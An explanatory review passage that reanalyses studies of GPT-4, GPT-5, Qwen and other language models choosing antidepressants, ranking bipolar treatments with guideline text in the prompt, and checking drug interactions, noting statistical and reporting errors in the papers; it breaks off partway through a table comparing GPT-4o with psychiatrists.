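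Roy Perlis, a psychiatrist at Massachusetts General Hospital, tested GPT-4 on ten vignettes of adults with major depressive disorder whose first antidepressant had not worked. He and his colleagues had written the vignettes for earlier research, and a panel of experienced clinicians had already judged how well each antidepressant on a list suited each patient. Over three days in April 2023, Perlis ran each vignette five times in ChatGPT, randomly changing the patients' ages and the medicines that had no bearing on the choice. He asked GPT-4 to rate every drug on the list as a best choice, a good choice, a less good choice, or a bad choice or contraindicated. GPT-4 tended to avoid giving clinical advice, whereas only 11% of the answers in the 2026 audit by Flathers and colleagues included a statement that the model was not qualified to give it.

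In 38 of the 50 runs (76%), the drugs that GPT-4 rated best included at least one that the panel considered optimal. In 24 of the 50 (48%), the drugs it rated best or good included at least one poor choice.

### How one answer can be both right and wrong

These two results can describe the same answer because GPT-4 rated a whole list of drugs. Consider an invented patient, an accountant of 41 who has been depressed for five months. Citalopram did not help him. He is obese, he has had seizures, and he is taking the antibiotic amoxicillin for an infected tooth. Here are four of the ratings that a panel and a model might give, also invented:

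| Drug | Panel | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Venlafaxine | Best | Best |
| Sertraline | Fair | Good |
| Mirtazapine | Poor | Less good |
| Bupropion | Poor | Good |

This answer would count towards the 76% because the model and the panel both rated venlafaxine best. It would also count towards the 48% because the model rated bupropion good for a man who has had seizures.

At least 12 of GPT-4's 50 answers must have been mixed in this way, since 38 and 24 add up to 12 more than 50. As many as 24 could have been. That leaves 14 to 26 answers that rated one of the panel's optimal drugs best and no poor choice best or good.

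The "at least one" criterion also makes both the 76% and the 48% easier to reach by chance. Suppose the panel marks three of 24 drugs as best and six as poor, and a program picks six drugs at random to rate best and another six to rate good. The chance that the program's best six include none of the panel's best three is 18/24 × 17/23 × 16/22, or 40%, so the program would succeed in 60% of its answers. It would also rate at least one poor choice best or good in 99% of them. If the real numbers were similar, GPT-4's 76% would be only moderately better than chance and its 48% far better. The paper does not report how many drugs GPT-4 rated best, so readers cannot calculate the real chance level from it.

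The 24 answers behind the 48% figure may range from second-rate options to harmful ones, so the figure doesn't show that half the answers were dangerous. Perlis describes these drugs as "less good or contraindicated" in the method and as a "poor choice or contraindicated" in the results, and the paper doesn't separate the merely inferior drugs from the contraindicated ones.

Rating a treatment "good" also differs somewhat from recommending it. When Flathers and colleagues had models both rate treatments and recommend them freely, the typical rank correlation between a treatment's average rating and how often models recommended it was 0.57. A doctor who had asked GPT-4 what to prescribe might have received fewer poor choices, or different ones.

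### The rules GPT-4 seemed to follow

Perlis also read GPT-4's explanations for its ratings. They referred to rules of thumb that prescribers commonly use, although he had not put those rules in the prompt. Applied correctly to the accountant, they work like this:

1. Avoid a drug that has already failed. This removes citalopram. It is also a reason to avoid escitalopram, which is the active half of the same compound.
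2. Prefer newer drugs, which patients usually tolerate better. Tricyclics and MAOIs move down the list.
3. Avoid drugs that could worsen another illness. Bupropion can provoke seizures, so it comes off the list.
4. Match side effects to the patient. Mirtazapine often causes weight gain, so it moves down.
5. Check for interactions with other medicines. Amoxicillin gives no reason to change the choice.

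Venlafaxine survives all five rules. Sertraline does too, unless the failure of citalopram counts against every SSRI.

GPT-4 was inconsistent about whether to try a second SSRI after one had failed. Some explanations counted the failure against SSRIs as a group, while other answers recommended another SSRI. A second SSRI is not necessarily a mistake, since NICE allows a switch within the same class. But if the advice changes from one patient to the next without a clinical reason, a doctor can't tell which policy to follow.

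GPT-4 made clearer errors in accounting for patients' weight. It often, and sensibly, favoured bupropion for obese patients and mirtazapine for patients who had lost weight. But it also often rated drugs that cause weight gain as good options for obese patients, sometimes while mentioning the weight gain in its explanation.

The bupropion error is the most dangerous that Perlis describes. GPT-4 generally avoided drugs that raise the risk of seizures in patients with a history of them, but in one run it rated bupropion good even though it cited the seizure risk as a reason for caution. The accountant's case shows how this can happen, because his weight is a reason to choose bupropion and his seizures are a reason to avoid it. A list of rules is not enough for such a patient unless it specifies that a serious danger overrides an advantage.

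GPT-4's choices for patients with an irregular heartbeat had a similar gap. The model avoided tricyclics, but not the SSRIs that can also disturb the heart's rhythm by prolonging the QT interval, part of the heart's electrical cycle.

Other explanations cited dangers that do not exist. GPT-4 advised against bupropion for patients with atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. For patients with eczema, it advised against drugs with anticholinergic effects, such as dry mouth and constipation. In one answer, it gave bupropion's use in helping people stop smoking as a reason to rate it lower for depression.

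Most of the drug interactions were invented too. GPT-4 warned against combining SSRIs with the antibiotic amoxicillin, although the liver enzymes involved in many antidepressant interactions do not break amoxicillin down. It also warned about clarithromycin, another antibiotic. Clarithromycin does block one of these enzymes, but GPT-4 applied the warning to drugs that the enzyme doesn't break down. It warned against combining MAOIs, which have some serious interactions, with almost any other medicine. The antibiotics were probably among the irrelevant medicines that Perlis added to the vignettes, in which case GPT-4 failed to ignore them.

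A real drug interaction has a known mechanism and a practical consequence. For example, bupropion, fluoxetine and paroxetine strongly block the main enzyme that breaks down the antidepressant vortioxetine. This roughly doubles the amount of vortioxetine in the body, so prescribers should halve its dose, according to *Optimizing the diagnosis and treatment of depression in primary care*.

An invented interaction usually does less immediate harm than a missed seizure risk, but it can lead GPT-4 to reject the drug that would have suited the patient best. The 48% figure does not include this kind of error, because it covers only the poor drugs that GPT-4 favoured.

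Perlis does not report how often most of these errors occurred, and he classified the explanations alone. Like models' explanations of social media posts, GPT-4's explanations may not show how it reached its ratings.

Even so, the explanations contain much sound pharmacology, which Perlis found encouraging. According to Psychiatric Times' *Artificial Intelligence in Psychopharmacology* (2026), he now argues that one of AI's most practical near-term uses is to give average practitioners the structured reasoning that experts apply by intuition. Invented interactions are a particular problem for that use because average practitioners are less likely than experts to notice them.

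### What the counts add up to

The paper gives the results for each vignette as a number of runs out of five:

| Runs out of five | Vignettes where GPT-4 rated an optimal drug best | Vignettes where GPT-4 rated a poor choice best or good |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Vignettes listed** | **10** | **9** |
| **Total runs** | **38** | **24** |

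The last column covers only nine of the ten vignettes. Those nine account for all 24 runs with a poor choice, so the tenth must have had none. GPT-4 therefore made no poor choices on two vignettes, the tenth and one of the nine. Perlis writes in the discussion that GPT-4 gave less suitable or contraindicated advice for "all but one vignette", but this should be all but two.

The paper's abstract also describes the 76% and 48% as shares of vignettes, but they are shares of runs. GPT-4 rated an optimal drug best in all five runs for seven of the ten vignettes, and rated a poor choice best or good at least once for eight of them. Massachusetts General Hospital repeats the mistake in a summary for clinicians, writing that "for 48% of vignettes, the model selected a poor or contraindicated option". "Selected" is also misleading, because GPT-4 may have rated several better drugs just as highly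 in the same answer.

The 50 runs tell us little about how GPT-4 would do with other patients. The table shows that for nine of the ten vignettes, GPT-4 rated an optimal drug best either every time or never, so repeating the vignettes made the 76% figure hardly more precise. If the 50 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 63% to 86%. Treating the ten vignettes as the sample gives a rough interval of 46% to 100%. The same method gives 19% to 77% for the rate of poor choices.

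Repeating the vignettes revealed more about poor choices. In six vignettes, GPT-4 rated a poor choice as best or good in some runs but not others. In three of those, it did so in only one of five runs, so a doctor who asked once would probably have missed the error.

### Whether GPT-4 did better than clinicians

Perlis compares the 76% with an earlier survey in which, he writes, clinicians selected an optimal treatment for 36% of vignettes. The 36% comes from *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), an experiment on how prescribers respond to computer advice. It is the prescribers' average score when they chose without advice, not the share of their choices that were optimal.

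The 220 American clinicians in the experiment, 195 of them psychiatrists, each chose one antidepressant per vignette. Five specialists had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient, and a choice scored 1 if their most common rating for that drug was best, 0.5 if it was fair and 0 if it was worst. The clinicians averaged 0.357. Because fair choices also earned points, the share of best choices could be anywhere from 0 to 36%.

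An earlier report of the same experiment makes a closer estimate possible. Jacobs, Perlis and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating AI Recommendations into the Pharmacologic Management of Major Depressive Disorder*, scored the choices on a four-point scale: 3 for best, 2 for reasonable, 1 for poor and 0 for worst. The mean without advice was 1.691 and the standard deviation 0.809. Suppose that the 2021 paper kept the same ratings but merged "poor" and "worst" into a single grade worth 0. If *b*, *r* and *p* are the shares of choices that were best, reasonable and poor, then:

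- *b* + *r*/2 = 0.357
- 3*b* + 2*r* + *p* = 1.691
- 9*b* + 4*r* + *p* = 0.809² + 1.691² = 3.514

By this calculation, about 20% of the answers were best, 32% reasonable, 46% poor and 2% worst. These figures are rough because the two analyses may not have included exactly the same answers.

Clinicians probably chose an optimal drug about one time in five. GPT-4's lead looks larger against that estimate, but GPT-4 had an easier task. Each clinician could name only one drug, while GPT-4 could rate any number of drugs "best" and was counted as correct if at least one of them was optimal. With the assumed list of 24 drugs, three of them optimal, one random choice would succeed 12.5% of the time, compared with 60% for six random choices.

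The comparison of poor choices is unfair to GPT-4. By the same estimate, about 48% of the clinicians' choices were poor or worst, the same as GPT-4's figure. But the clinicians' figure counts only the drug each of them named as the one to prescribe, while GPT-4's counts every answer in which the model rated at least one poor drug "good", regardless of which drug it rated best.

The cases differ too. Jacobs and colleagues used five vignettes and Perlis used ten, so at least half of GPT-4's cases were not in the clinicians' test. Those cases may have been easier or harder than the ones the clinicians saw.

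The 76% and 36% figures do not show whether GPT-4 chose better or worse than clinicians. A fair test would give both the same vignettes, ask each for a single drug and score the answers the same way. The published totals do not show which drug GPT-4 would have put first, so its score on such a test can't be calculated from them.

The clinicians' low score may also reflect reasonable disagreement with the specialists. In a later study of treatment-resistant depression, Perlis and Verhaak (2025) had two experts rank the five best next treatments for each vignette. Other expert psychopharmacologists chose the same top treatment in only 9 of 140 answers (6.4%). That test was stricter than the 2021 one, where several drugs could count as best. But if experts so rarely agree on the top choice, differing from a panel is weak evidence that a clinician or a model has chosen badly. Choosing a contraindicated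 drug is a more serious error because the drug is known to be dangerous for that patient.

### No repeat on newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of this test on a model from 2025 or 2026. The error rates describe GPT-4 as it was in April 2023, and it is unknown how today's leading models would rate the same drugs for the same ten patients.

The study by Perlis and Verhaak comes closest. They gave 20 new vignettes to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, with a synopsis of treatment guidelines in the prompt. It ranked the experts' first choice highest in 114 of 320 runs (35.6%), and none of its choices were poor or contraindicated. GPT-4's figure for poor choices was 48%, but the model, patients, prompt and scoring all changed between the two studies, so we can't tell which change was responsible for the difference.

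*PsychBench* (2025) tested 16 models, including GPT-4, on psychiatric patients' records instead of short vignettes. The models ranked drugs from a list, and most scored only about 10% for their first choice. The errors included overlooking the patient's treatment history and giving too little weight to adverse reactions. The problems in Perlis's test were therefore not limited to his ten cases, though these models are also old now.

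Flathers and colleagues tested recent models, but only on first treatments and without predefined correct answers, so their audit doesn't show how often a current model would favour a poor choice after a first drug has failed.

Repeating Perlis's test would take only 50 runs per model. A good repeat would add new patients to the original ten, because Jacobs and colleagues published their five vignettes in 2021, and both GPT-4 and newer models may have been trained on them.

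## Adding treatment guidelines to the prompt

In 2023, GPT-4 rated antidepressants for Perlis's ten vignettes using only a description of the patient, a list of drugs and what it had learned in training. A natural next step is to give the model a treatment guideline. *PsychBench* provides one reason to try this. With a language model's help, junior psychiatrists in the study chose drugs more accurately, but nobody's prescribing followed guidelines noticeably more closely. *PsychBench* attributes this lack of improvement to the models' unreliable knowledge of guidelines.

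### What goes into the prompt

Perlis and colleagues added treatment guidelines to a model's prompt and tested this "augmented" model, as they call it, on bipolar depression. Their prompt had three parts. The patient below is invented.

| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | The clinical setting, and a request to rank the five best next treatments |
| Guideline | An excerpt on drug treatment for bipolar depression, from the 2023 guideline for American veterans' hospitals |
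| Vignette | A teacher of 44 with bipolar disorder has been depressed for two months. She takes lamotrigine. She stopped quetiapine because she gained weight, and her kidneys work poorly. |

The prompt contains a guideline excerpt and a patient vignette, and the model returns a ranked list of five drugs. Only the vignette changes from one patient to the next. Drugs that the excerpt recommends are more likely to appear near the top of the list, which can improve or worsen the ranking. If the excerpt favours quetiapine but the patient has had a bad experience with it, the model still has to take that experience into account.

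A hospital pharmacist can read a guideline excerpt in a prompt and replace it the day the guideline changes. Fine-tuning requires more training when a guideline is revised, and no one can look up the sentence behind a recommendation. Retrieval searches a library for each question, so it can draw on more text than fits in a prompt, but if the search misses a relevant passage, such as one on kidney disease, the model answers without it. A fixed excerpt avoids that risk, though someone has to choose what to include.

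A busy doctor is more likely to attach a guideline file to an ordinary chatbot than to use a formal retrieval system. *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* (2026) tested attaching cancer guidelines this way and warns against confusing it with formal retrieval. The researchers did not control how the chatbots divided or searched the files, or record which passages they used. A doctor who does the same cannot tell whether the relevant page influenced the answer.

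### Bipolar depression, with and without the guideline

Perlis and colleagues based their 50 vignettes on the approximate frequency of treatments in the records of two academic medical centres and their affiliated hospitals. The vignettes listed other illnesses, past and current drugs and the course of the illness, along with distracting details such as the patient's occupation.

Three experts, each with more than 20 years' practice in mood disorders, ranked the five best and five worst next drugs for every patient. The drug with the best average ranking was counted as the correct answer. GPT-4 Turbo, without web access, then ranked drugs in 1,000 runs with the guideline excerpt and 1,000 without it. Twenty-seven community clinicians, mostly psychiatrists and psychiatric nurse practitioners, also ranked drugs for some of the same patients.

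| | GPT-4 Turbo with guideline | GPT-4 Turbo alone | Community clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' favourite ranked first | 50.8% | 23.4% | 23.1% |
| Experts' favourite in the top three | 84.4% | 72.4% | 49.0% |
| Experts' favourite in the top five | 94.9% | 90.6% | 58.4% |
| Drugs in common with the experts' five, on average | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The paper's abstract gives 23.0% for GPT-4 Turbo alone, but this is a misprint, because the count was 234 of 1,000 runs.

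Adding the guideline mainly changed the order of the list. Even without it, GPT-4 Turbo included the experts' favourite in nine lists out of ten, but ranked it second or third about twice as often as first. The guideline text would therefore help a doctor who prescribes whatever is at the top much more than one who weighs all five suggestions.

Some of the improvement also came from naming popular drugs more often. Kappa was 0.09 without the guideline and 0.31 with it. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement that chance alone would produce:

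chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) ÷ (1 − kappa)

Chance agreement is about 16% for GPT-4 Turbo alone and 29% with the guideline. It rises when the model and the experts keep choosing the same few drugs, whoever the patient is, so the excerpt probably steered the model towards drugs that the experts often favoured. The rest of the gain reflects better matching of drugs to individual patients, with agreement above chance rising from about 8 percentage points to 22.

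The paper's 95% confidence interval for the 50.8% is 47.7% to 53.9%, but that assumes all 1,000 runs are independent. Counting each vignette only once widens the interval to roughly 37% to 65%. The guideline still shows a benefit after this correction. Even on the pessimistic assumption that GPT-4 Turbo never succeeded on the same vignette both with and without the guideline, the gain would be between 5 and 50 percentage points.

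The comparison with clinicians is less reliable. GPT-4 Turbo alone did about as well as the clinicians at naming the experts' top choice, and did better than them only with the guideline in its prompt. The paper does not mention giving the clinicians the same excerpt, so they may have answered from memory. They were also volunteers from a continuing education programme, and typically only four answered each vignette.

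The experts and the model may also have agreed because both were following the guideline. The results were similar when the researchers left out one expert who had helped to develop guidelines, but this does not rule out the explanation, since the other two presumably knew the guidelines well too. The three experts agreed only slightly with one another (kappas of 0.10 to 0.22), which limits how well any model could match them.

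### Whether the guideline made the advice safer

Adding the guideline improved GPT-4 Turbo's ranking but did not reduce its poor choices. The model listed at least one poor choice in 12.0% of runs with the guideline and 10.8% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.4).

The guideline may have prevented the worst lists. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo included two poor choices in 32 of its 1,000 lists. With it, the model never included more than one. The difference in total poor choices was small, at 140 of 5,000 drugs without the guideline and 120 of 5,000 with it. Because each vignette was run 20 times, the 32 lists could all come from two vignettes.

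Perlis and colleagues nevertheless write that putting knowledge in the prompt makes contraindicated recommendations less likely. They compare their result with the 48% from the 2023 test, but in that test GPT-4 rated a whole list of drugs for a different illness, whereas here the model named only five. GPT-4 Turbo's rate was 10.8% without the guideline, so the guideline cannot explain the drop from 48% to 10.8%.

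Adding guidelines probably did not help because they describe what works for a disorder, while the danger often comes from the patient's other illnesses. An excerpt that supports lithium for bipolar depression does not make lithium safe for a patient with poor kidney function. To avoid that mistake, the model needs information about the drug and has to apply it to the right detail in the vignette.

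Supplying the wrong guideline could itself cause harm. Suppose the teacher's record leaves out her past episodes of hypomania, so the hospital's software loads the guideline for major depressive disorder. The model may then recommend an antidepressant alone, which would be consistent with the text it received but might be wrong for her.

A drug counted as a poor choice if even one of the three experts put it among the five worst, so the 12.0% is not the share of dangerous lists. Some of these drugs may have been only second-rate, or a matter of expert preference. The community clinicians included a poor choice in their own lists of five more often, at a rate of 22.0% in the paper's text and 24.4% in its table. GPT-4 Turbo therefore avoided poor choices better than these clinicians did, with or without the guideline.

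### Treatment-resistant depression and a small open model

In *Clinical decision support for pharmacologic management of treatment-resistant depression*, Perlis, Verhaak and colleagues (2025) studied treatment-resistant depression instead of bipolar depression and replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Qwen 2.5 7B, a far smaller open model from Alibaba. The prompt again included guideline text, this time a synopsis. They varied the patients' sex and race across the 20 vignettes, for a total of 320 runs. Community clinicians and a second group of experts also answered vignettes.

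| | Matched the two experts' first choice | 95% confidence interval | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B with guidelines | 114 of 320 (35.6%) | 30.6% to 41.0% | 0.34 |
| Community clinicians | 12 of 91 (13.2%) | 7.7% to 21.6% | 0.10 |
| Second group of experts | 9 of 140 (6.4%) | 3.4% to 11.8% | 0.03 |

Qwen's kappa was slightly higher than GPT-4 Turbo's, even though its raw agreement with experts was lower (35.6% versus 50.8%). By the same formula as before, chance agreement in the Qwen study was only about 2%, because the choices were spread over many more treatments. The two studies used different patients and experts, so they cannot show which model is better at choosing drugs, but they suggest that a small model with guideline text can agree with specialists about as well as a much larger one.

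The experts in the second group matched less often than the community clinicians, though the difference may be due to chance. Because the experts disagreed so much, the score mostly measures agreement with two particular people. Qwen may have matched those two more often because the guideline synopsis resembled how they prescribed. The main results do not include Qwen without the synopsis, so they do not show how much of its score came from the guideline text.

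Qwen made no poor choices, which is encouraging, but it was tested on only 20 patients. As a rule of thumb, an event that never occurs in a sample of *n* could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*. That limit would be under 1% for 320 independent runs, but it is 15% for 20 patients, which is higher than the 12.0% in the bipolar study. Qwen's true rate of poor choices could therefore be as high as that of guideline-prompted GPT-4 Turbo.

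### Running the model inside the hospital

The "7B" in Qwen's name means it has roughly seven billion weights. At two bytes each, these take up about 14 gigabytes, so the model fits on a single good graphics card. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up under 4 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary laptop. A hospital can download the weights and run the model on its own machines. The leading commercial models run only on servers belonging to their developers or to cloud companies, so a hospital using one has to send the patient's description to those servers.

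This matters a good deal in psychiatry, where the description may mention a suicide attempt, drug use or an affair. *Bridging the gap* (2025), a guide to introducing language models in healthcare, rules out public chatbots because they typically log conversations for further training. It recommends hosting the model locally or on secure servers that the hospital owns. It also states that European and American privacy rules forbid disclosing patient information to the companies that host models. This overstates the law, because American hospitals can share records with an outside company that signs a contract to protect them, though they then rely on that company's security.

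Researchers in other specialties have used small models for the same reason. *Leveraging Guideline-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems with Large Language Models* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, ran several 7-billion-parameter models locally so that patient data would not go to external servers. In *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*, Nahm, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue similarly for running models locally in clinics that hold identifiable photographs.

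A local copy also stays the same until the hospital changes it. Of the 41 models in the audit by Flathers and colleagues, only five had a dated version that the researchers could specify. Developers can update some of the others without notice. However, Flathers and colleagues also cite research in which a model's advice on treating depression shifted although neither its weights nor its prompt had changed. In Lin's interview study, compressing Qwen and changing its supporting software altered many screening decisions, so a hospital that compresses the model to fit its hardware has to test the compressed version.

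Running a model locally requires equipment and staff, and often means accepting lower accuracy. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (2026), a study of radiology reports, the open models did worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat. *Generative Language Models for Disease Treatment Recommendations* (2026), a review, found that most studies of treatment advice use closed commercial models, with small open ones as the alternative for those who want privacy or fine-tuning. No published study appears to have compared a small local model with a current leading model on the same depression vignettes, with both given the same guideline. A hospital choosing between them would need that comparison.

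### Searching the guideline instead

Open models can also run in the cloud. UBC CIC's *AI-Powered Clinical Guideline Assistant* describes a University of British Columbia prototype that runs an open Llama model on Amazon's cloud to help clinicians use the Canadian guidelines for mood and anxiety disorders. The prototype retrieves relevant parts of the guidelines and shows the clinician links to them.

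The UBC Department of Psychiatry (2025) concluded that a basic version, which only searches the Canadian depression and bipolar guidelines and passes the results to a model, would make up too much to be safe in a clinic. The version the team tested on bipolar disorder has extra steps. A small model first sorts the question by type of illness, such as bipolar I depression or bipolar I mania. The software then searches the matching guideline sections for similar meaning and exact words. Finally, Llama receives the retrieved passages, with instructions to list the patient's characteristics, rule out unsuitable drugs and answer only from those passages.

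Six psychiatrists who knew the guideline well each wrote questions about 21 vignettes and compared the system's answers with those of Llama alone, without knowing which was which. They judged 63.5% of the answers with retrieval fully consistent with the guideline, against 19.0% without retrieval. Major departures from the guideline fell from 38.1% to 7.9%. This is a much clearer reduction in serious errors than Perlis and colleagues found, but the psychiatrists were scoring something different, consistency with the guideline, and a consistent answer could still be unwise. In one case the system suggested risperidone after paliperidone had failed. The guideline does not advise against this, but a psychiatrist marked the answer down because the body turns risperidone into paliperidone.

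Ten of the 126 answers with retrieval contained a major departure, and in six of these the search seems to have failed to supply the right passages. Some concerned an adolescent with mania. The search matched words such as "youth" but often missed a teenager's age when it was given in years, so Llama received the advice for adults. A clinician might not notice that the links in a fluent answer led to the wrong section of a real guideline.

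These results cover all phases of bipolar disorder and include no separate result for major depressive disorder. *Bipolar Guideline chatbot* (Nunez, 2025) lists a companion chatbot for depression, but no test of it appears to be public as of December 2026. The large review by Leung and colleagues does not fill this gap either, because it excluded systems that use retrieval or fine-tuning.

In all of these tests, professionals wrote the patient's description. A system that interviews patients directly has to translate their words into medical terms before any guideline can help. Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, measured errors at this stage in a decision aid from the same project as the one Alemi and colleagues describe. The aid bases its drug advice on health records instead of guidelines, but it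 must first identify the patient's illnesses and medicines from conversation.

A language model played the patients in the study's 500 conversations. One simulated patient might name a drug and its dose, while another might mention only a morning pill for nerves. The decision aid's first guess at the medical term was right 47.6% of the time for patients with limited health literacy, compared with 81.9% for those with proficient health literacy. Its antidepressant recommendations were also less accurate for the limited-literacy group. Real patients may be easier or harder to understand than simulated ones. But a model with treatment guidelines in its prompt would face the same problem if it took the history itself, because it could not apply a warning against combining two drugs if it had failed to recognise one of them.

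## Checking side effects and interactions, and answering patients' questions

Before prescribing an antidepressant, a clinician checks it against the patient's other medicines, illnesses and history. Treatment guidelines mention some of the dangers, but clinicians usually look up the details in drug labels or interaction databases. There are eight main dangers to check for:

| Danger | How it arises | Example |
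|---|---|---|
| Serotonin syndrome | Two drugs that both raise serotonin overstimulate the nervous system, causing sweating, jerking muscles and sometimes a fatal fever | Venlafaxine with linezolid, an antibiotic that also acts as an MAOI |
| Disturbed heart rhythm | The drug slows the flow of potassium that resets the heart's electrical charge after each beat | Citalopram in someone with a long QT interval |
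| Liver-enzyme interaction | One drug blocks the enzyme that processes another | Paroxetine stops the body turning codeine into morphine, so the codeine relieves little pain |
| Seizure | The drug makes it easier for groups of brain cells to fire together | Bupropion in someone with epilepsy |
| Low sodium | The drug triggers a hormone that makes the kidneys hold on to water, which dilutes the blood | An SSRI in an older person who takes a diuretic |
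| Switch into mania | The drug increases signalling by serotonin, noradrenaline or both, though nobody knows exactly how this sets off mania | A tricyclic in someone with undiagnosed bipolar disorder |
| Harm in pregnancy | The drug crosses the placenta | A newborn may be jittery or breathe poorly for a few days after exposure to an SSRI |
| Withdrawal | The brain adapts to the drug and needs time to readjust without it | Dizziness and "electric shock" sensations after missed doses of venlafaxine |

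These dangers don't always rule a drug out. In pregnancy, for example, the clinician also has to consider the harm that untreated depression can do to mother and child.

### One patient's drug list

An invented 76-year-old patient is depressed, and her doctor is considering escitalopram. She takes warfarin to prevent blood clots, omeprazole for acid reflux, the diuretic hydrochlorothiazide for high blood pressure, and eye drops for dryness. The doctor has also noted that the patient buys "something from the chemist" for her knees, and that in her fifties she once repainted her whole house in a week on three hours' sleep a night.

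An interaction database works through the drugs in pairs. A list of *n* drugs contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so these five make ten, four of which involve escitalopram. The software looks up each pair and returns a severity rating and some advice. A language model can read the whole note. This is what each might contribute if it worked well:

| Fact in the note | Interaction database | Language model |
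|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | Warns of bleeding | Gives the same warning |
| Omeprazole | Warns that it slows the breakdown of escitalopram, and suggests another acid-reducing drug or a change of dose | Gives the same warning and advice |
| Hydrochlorothiazide | Warns of low sodium | Gives the same warning and adds that her age raises the risk |
| Eye drops | No warning | No warning |
| "Something from the chemist" | No warning, because there is no drug name to look up | Suggests asking whether it is ibuprofen, which would make bleeding more likely |
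| The week of painting | No warning | Suggests asking about bipolar disorder before prescribing any antidepressant |

The model's advantage is in the last two rows, but a model can miss a real interaction or invent one for the eye drops.

### What GPT-5 caught and what it wrongly flagged

In *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety*, Lee, Simon and colleagues (2026) tested the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, on 40 invented patients about to have surgery. They gave it each patient's age, drugs and operation, asked about interactions, and compared its answers with Lexicomp, a professional interaction database. The paper lists 20 of the cases, 18 of which include an antidepressant.

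The researchers ran each case twice and scored 76 of the 80 answers correct. The four incorrect answers each identified a major interaction but left something out. One didn't mention that fluoxetine affects how the body breaks down methadone, and another gave too little advice on combining escitalopram with omeprazole. GPT-5 answered each of these four cases correctly in its other run. Every case contained an interaction, so the test could not measure false alarms.

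*Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) used the real drug lists of 101 intensive-care patients in Turkey. The researchers asked GPT-5 to report only major or contraindicated interactions, then looked up its 726 alerts in UpToDate, another professional reference.

| UpToDate's rating | GPT-5's alerts | Share |
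|---|---|---|
| Avoid the combination | 21 | 3% |
| Consider changing the treatment | 59 | 8% |
| Monitor the patient | 262 | 36% |
| No action needed | 35 | 5% |
| No known interaction | 349 | 48% |

Only 80 of GPT-5's alerts (11%) concerned interactions that UpToDate also rated as serious. GPT-5 missed at least 25 other interactions with that rating, so it found at most about three-quarters of the serious ones. It raised about seven alerts per patient. Patients typically took eight drugs, which form 28 pairs, so GPT-5 rated roughly a quarter of pairs as major or worse.

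Some of the 349 alerts may be more reasonable than they look. The researchers did not count deliberate combinations, such as two or three drugs for blood pressure, as interactions, but they did not prompt GPT-5 to ignore them.

The sensitivity of 69.8% in the paper's abstract is misleading because it concerns only whether GPT-5 and UpToDate chose the same one of the two most serious ratings, in 84 of the 101 patients. It also appears to be mislabelled, since the paper's own counts give a sensitivity of 81.5% and a precision of 69.8%. The paper also states that each of these 84 patients had a serious interaction according to UpToDate, yet it reports a median of zero UpToDate interactions, which would mean that at least half of the 101 patients had none. This inconsistency is harder to explain. The alert counts are more informative than the abstract's percentages, but they need some caution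 because they come from the same data.

The two studies tested GPT-5 within about a month of each other, and their results are compatible because a model that flags too many pairs will do well when every case contains a real interaction. GPT-3.5 had the opposite fault in one older study that Lee and colleagues cite, where it caught only 6% to 16% of interactions in hospital patients but raised few false alarms. In another, it recognised 39 of 40 common interactions. Well-known pairs are evidently much easier to recognise than interactions in the long medication lists of real patients.

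GPT-3.5 also had trouble with broader drug questions. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three blinded evaluators compared GPT-3.5's and physicians' answers to 70 real questions from health professionals. All three found factual errors more often in GPT-3.5's answers.

Databases are an imperfect standard because they disagree. *Retrospective cohort observation on psychotropic drug-drug interaction and identification utility* (Pinkoh, Rodsiri and Wainipitapong, 2023) compared three on the medicines prescribed to psychiatric inpatients. Drugs.com flagged the most interactions, while Lexicomp covered more of the prescribed drugs and gave more usable advice, according to the summary in *An Interactive Platform for Unified Assessment of Drug-Drug Interactions* (2025). Some of GPT-5's extra alerts might therefore have matched a different database. Still, a pharmacist can trace a database's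 warning to its entry.

Language models are also less reliable when a conversation only implies a drug risk, although this is where they should have the advantage. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found this using 2,443 simulated consultations, half containing a drug interaction and half a contraindication. For example, a model that recognises the danger of ibuprofen with warfarin might miss it when the note mentions only "something from the chemist".

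### Looking up the drug before answering

Retrieval can supply facts that a model lacks. *DART* (2025) tested a version of this by giving models summaries of Italian regulatory documents. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, detected 22.9% of interactions on its own and 84.3% with the summaries. With them, it did better than most of the four web-based checkers in the same test. Even without the summaries, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did about as well as the checkers or better.

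That gain is in sensitivity. A hospital would also need to know the false-alarm rate before replacing its database, as GPT-5's results in intensive care show.

Silva and Gomes (2025) built a retrieval-based assistant for antidepressant prescribing. Leung and colleagues report that this kind of psychiatric medication support performed well, especially with GPT-4o, but they give no error rate, so a clinic can't judge from their report how many dangerous drug combinations the assistant would miss.

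### When the patient asks

In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*, Hish, Nagendran and Compton (2026) cite research finding that nearly half of patients with major psychiatric disorders do not take their medicines fully as prescribed. They suggest that a chatbot could explain what a drug is for and what side effects to expect, leaving more of the appointment for other matters. They trained their model only on patient-education material and used escitalopram as the test case. Restricting the material may keep out bad information, but a general leaflet cannot cover every combination of medicines a patient might take.

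*ChatGPT-4o vs Psychiatrists in Responding to Common Antidepressant Concerns* (Senturk and Koparal, 2026) compared GPT-4o with 26 psychiatrists on questions drawn from treatment guidelines. Two other psychiatrists rated the answers for accuracy and conciseness without knowing who had written them, and software scored readability and clarity.

| Measure | Finding | p value |
|---|---|---|
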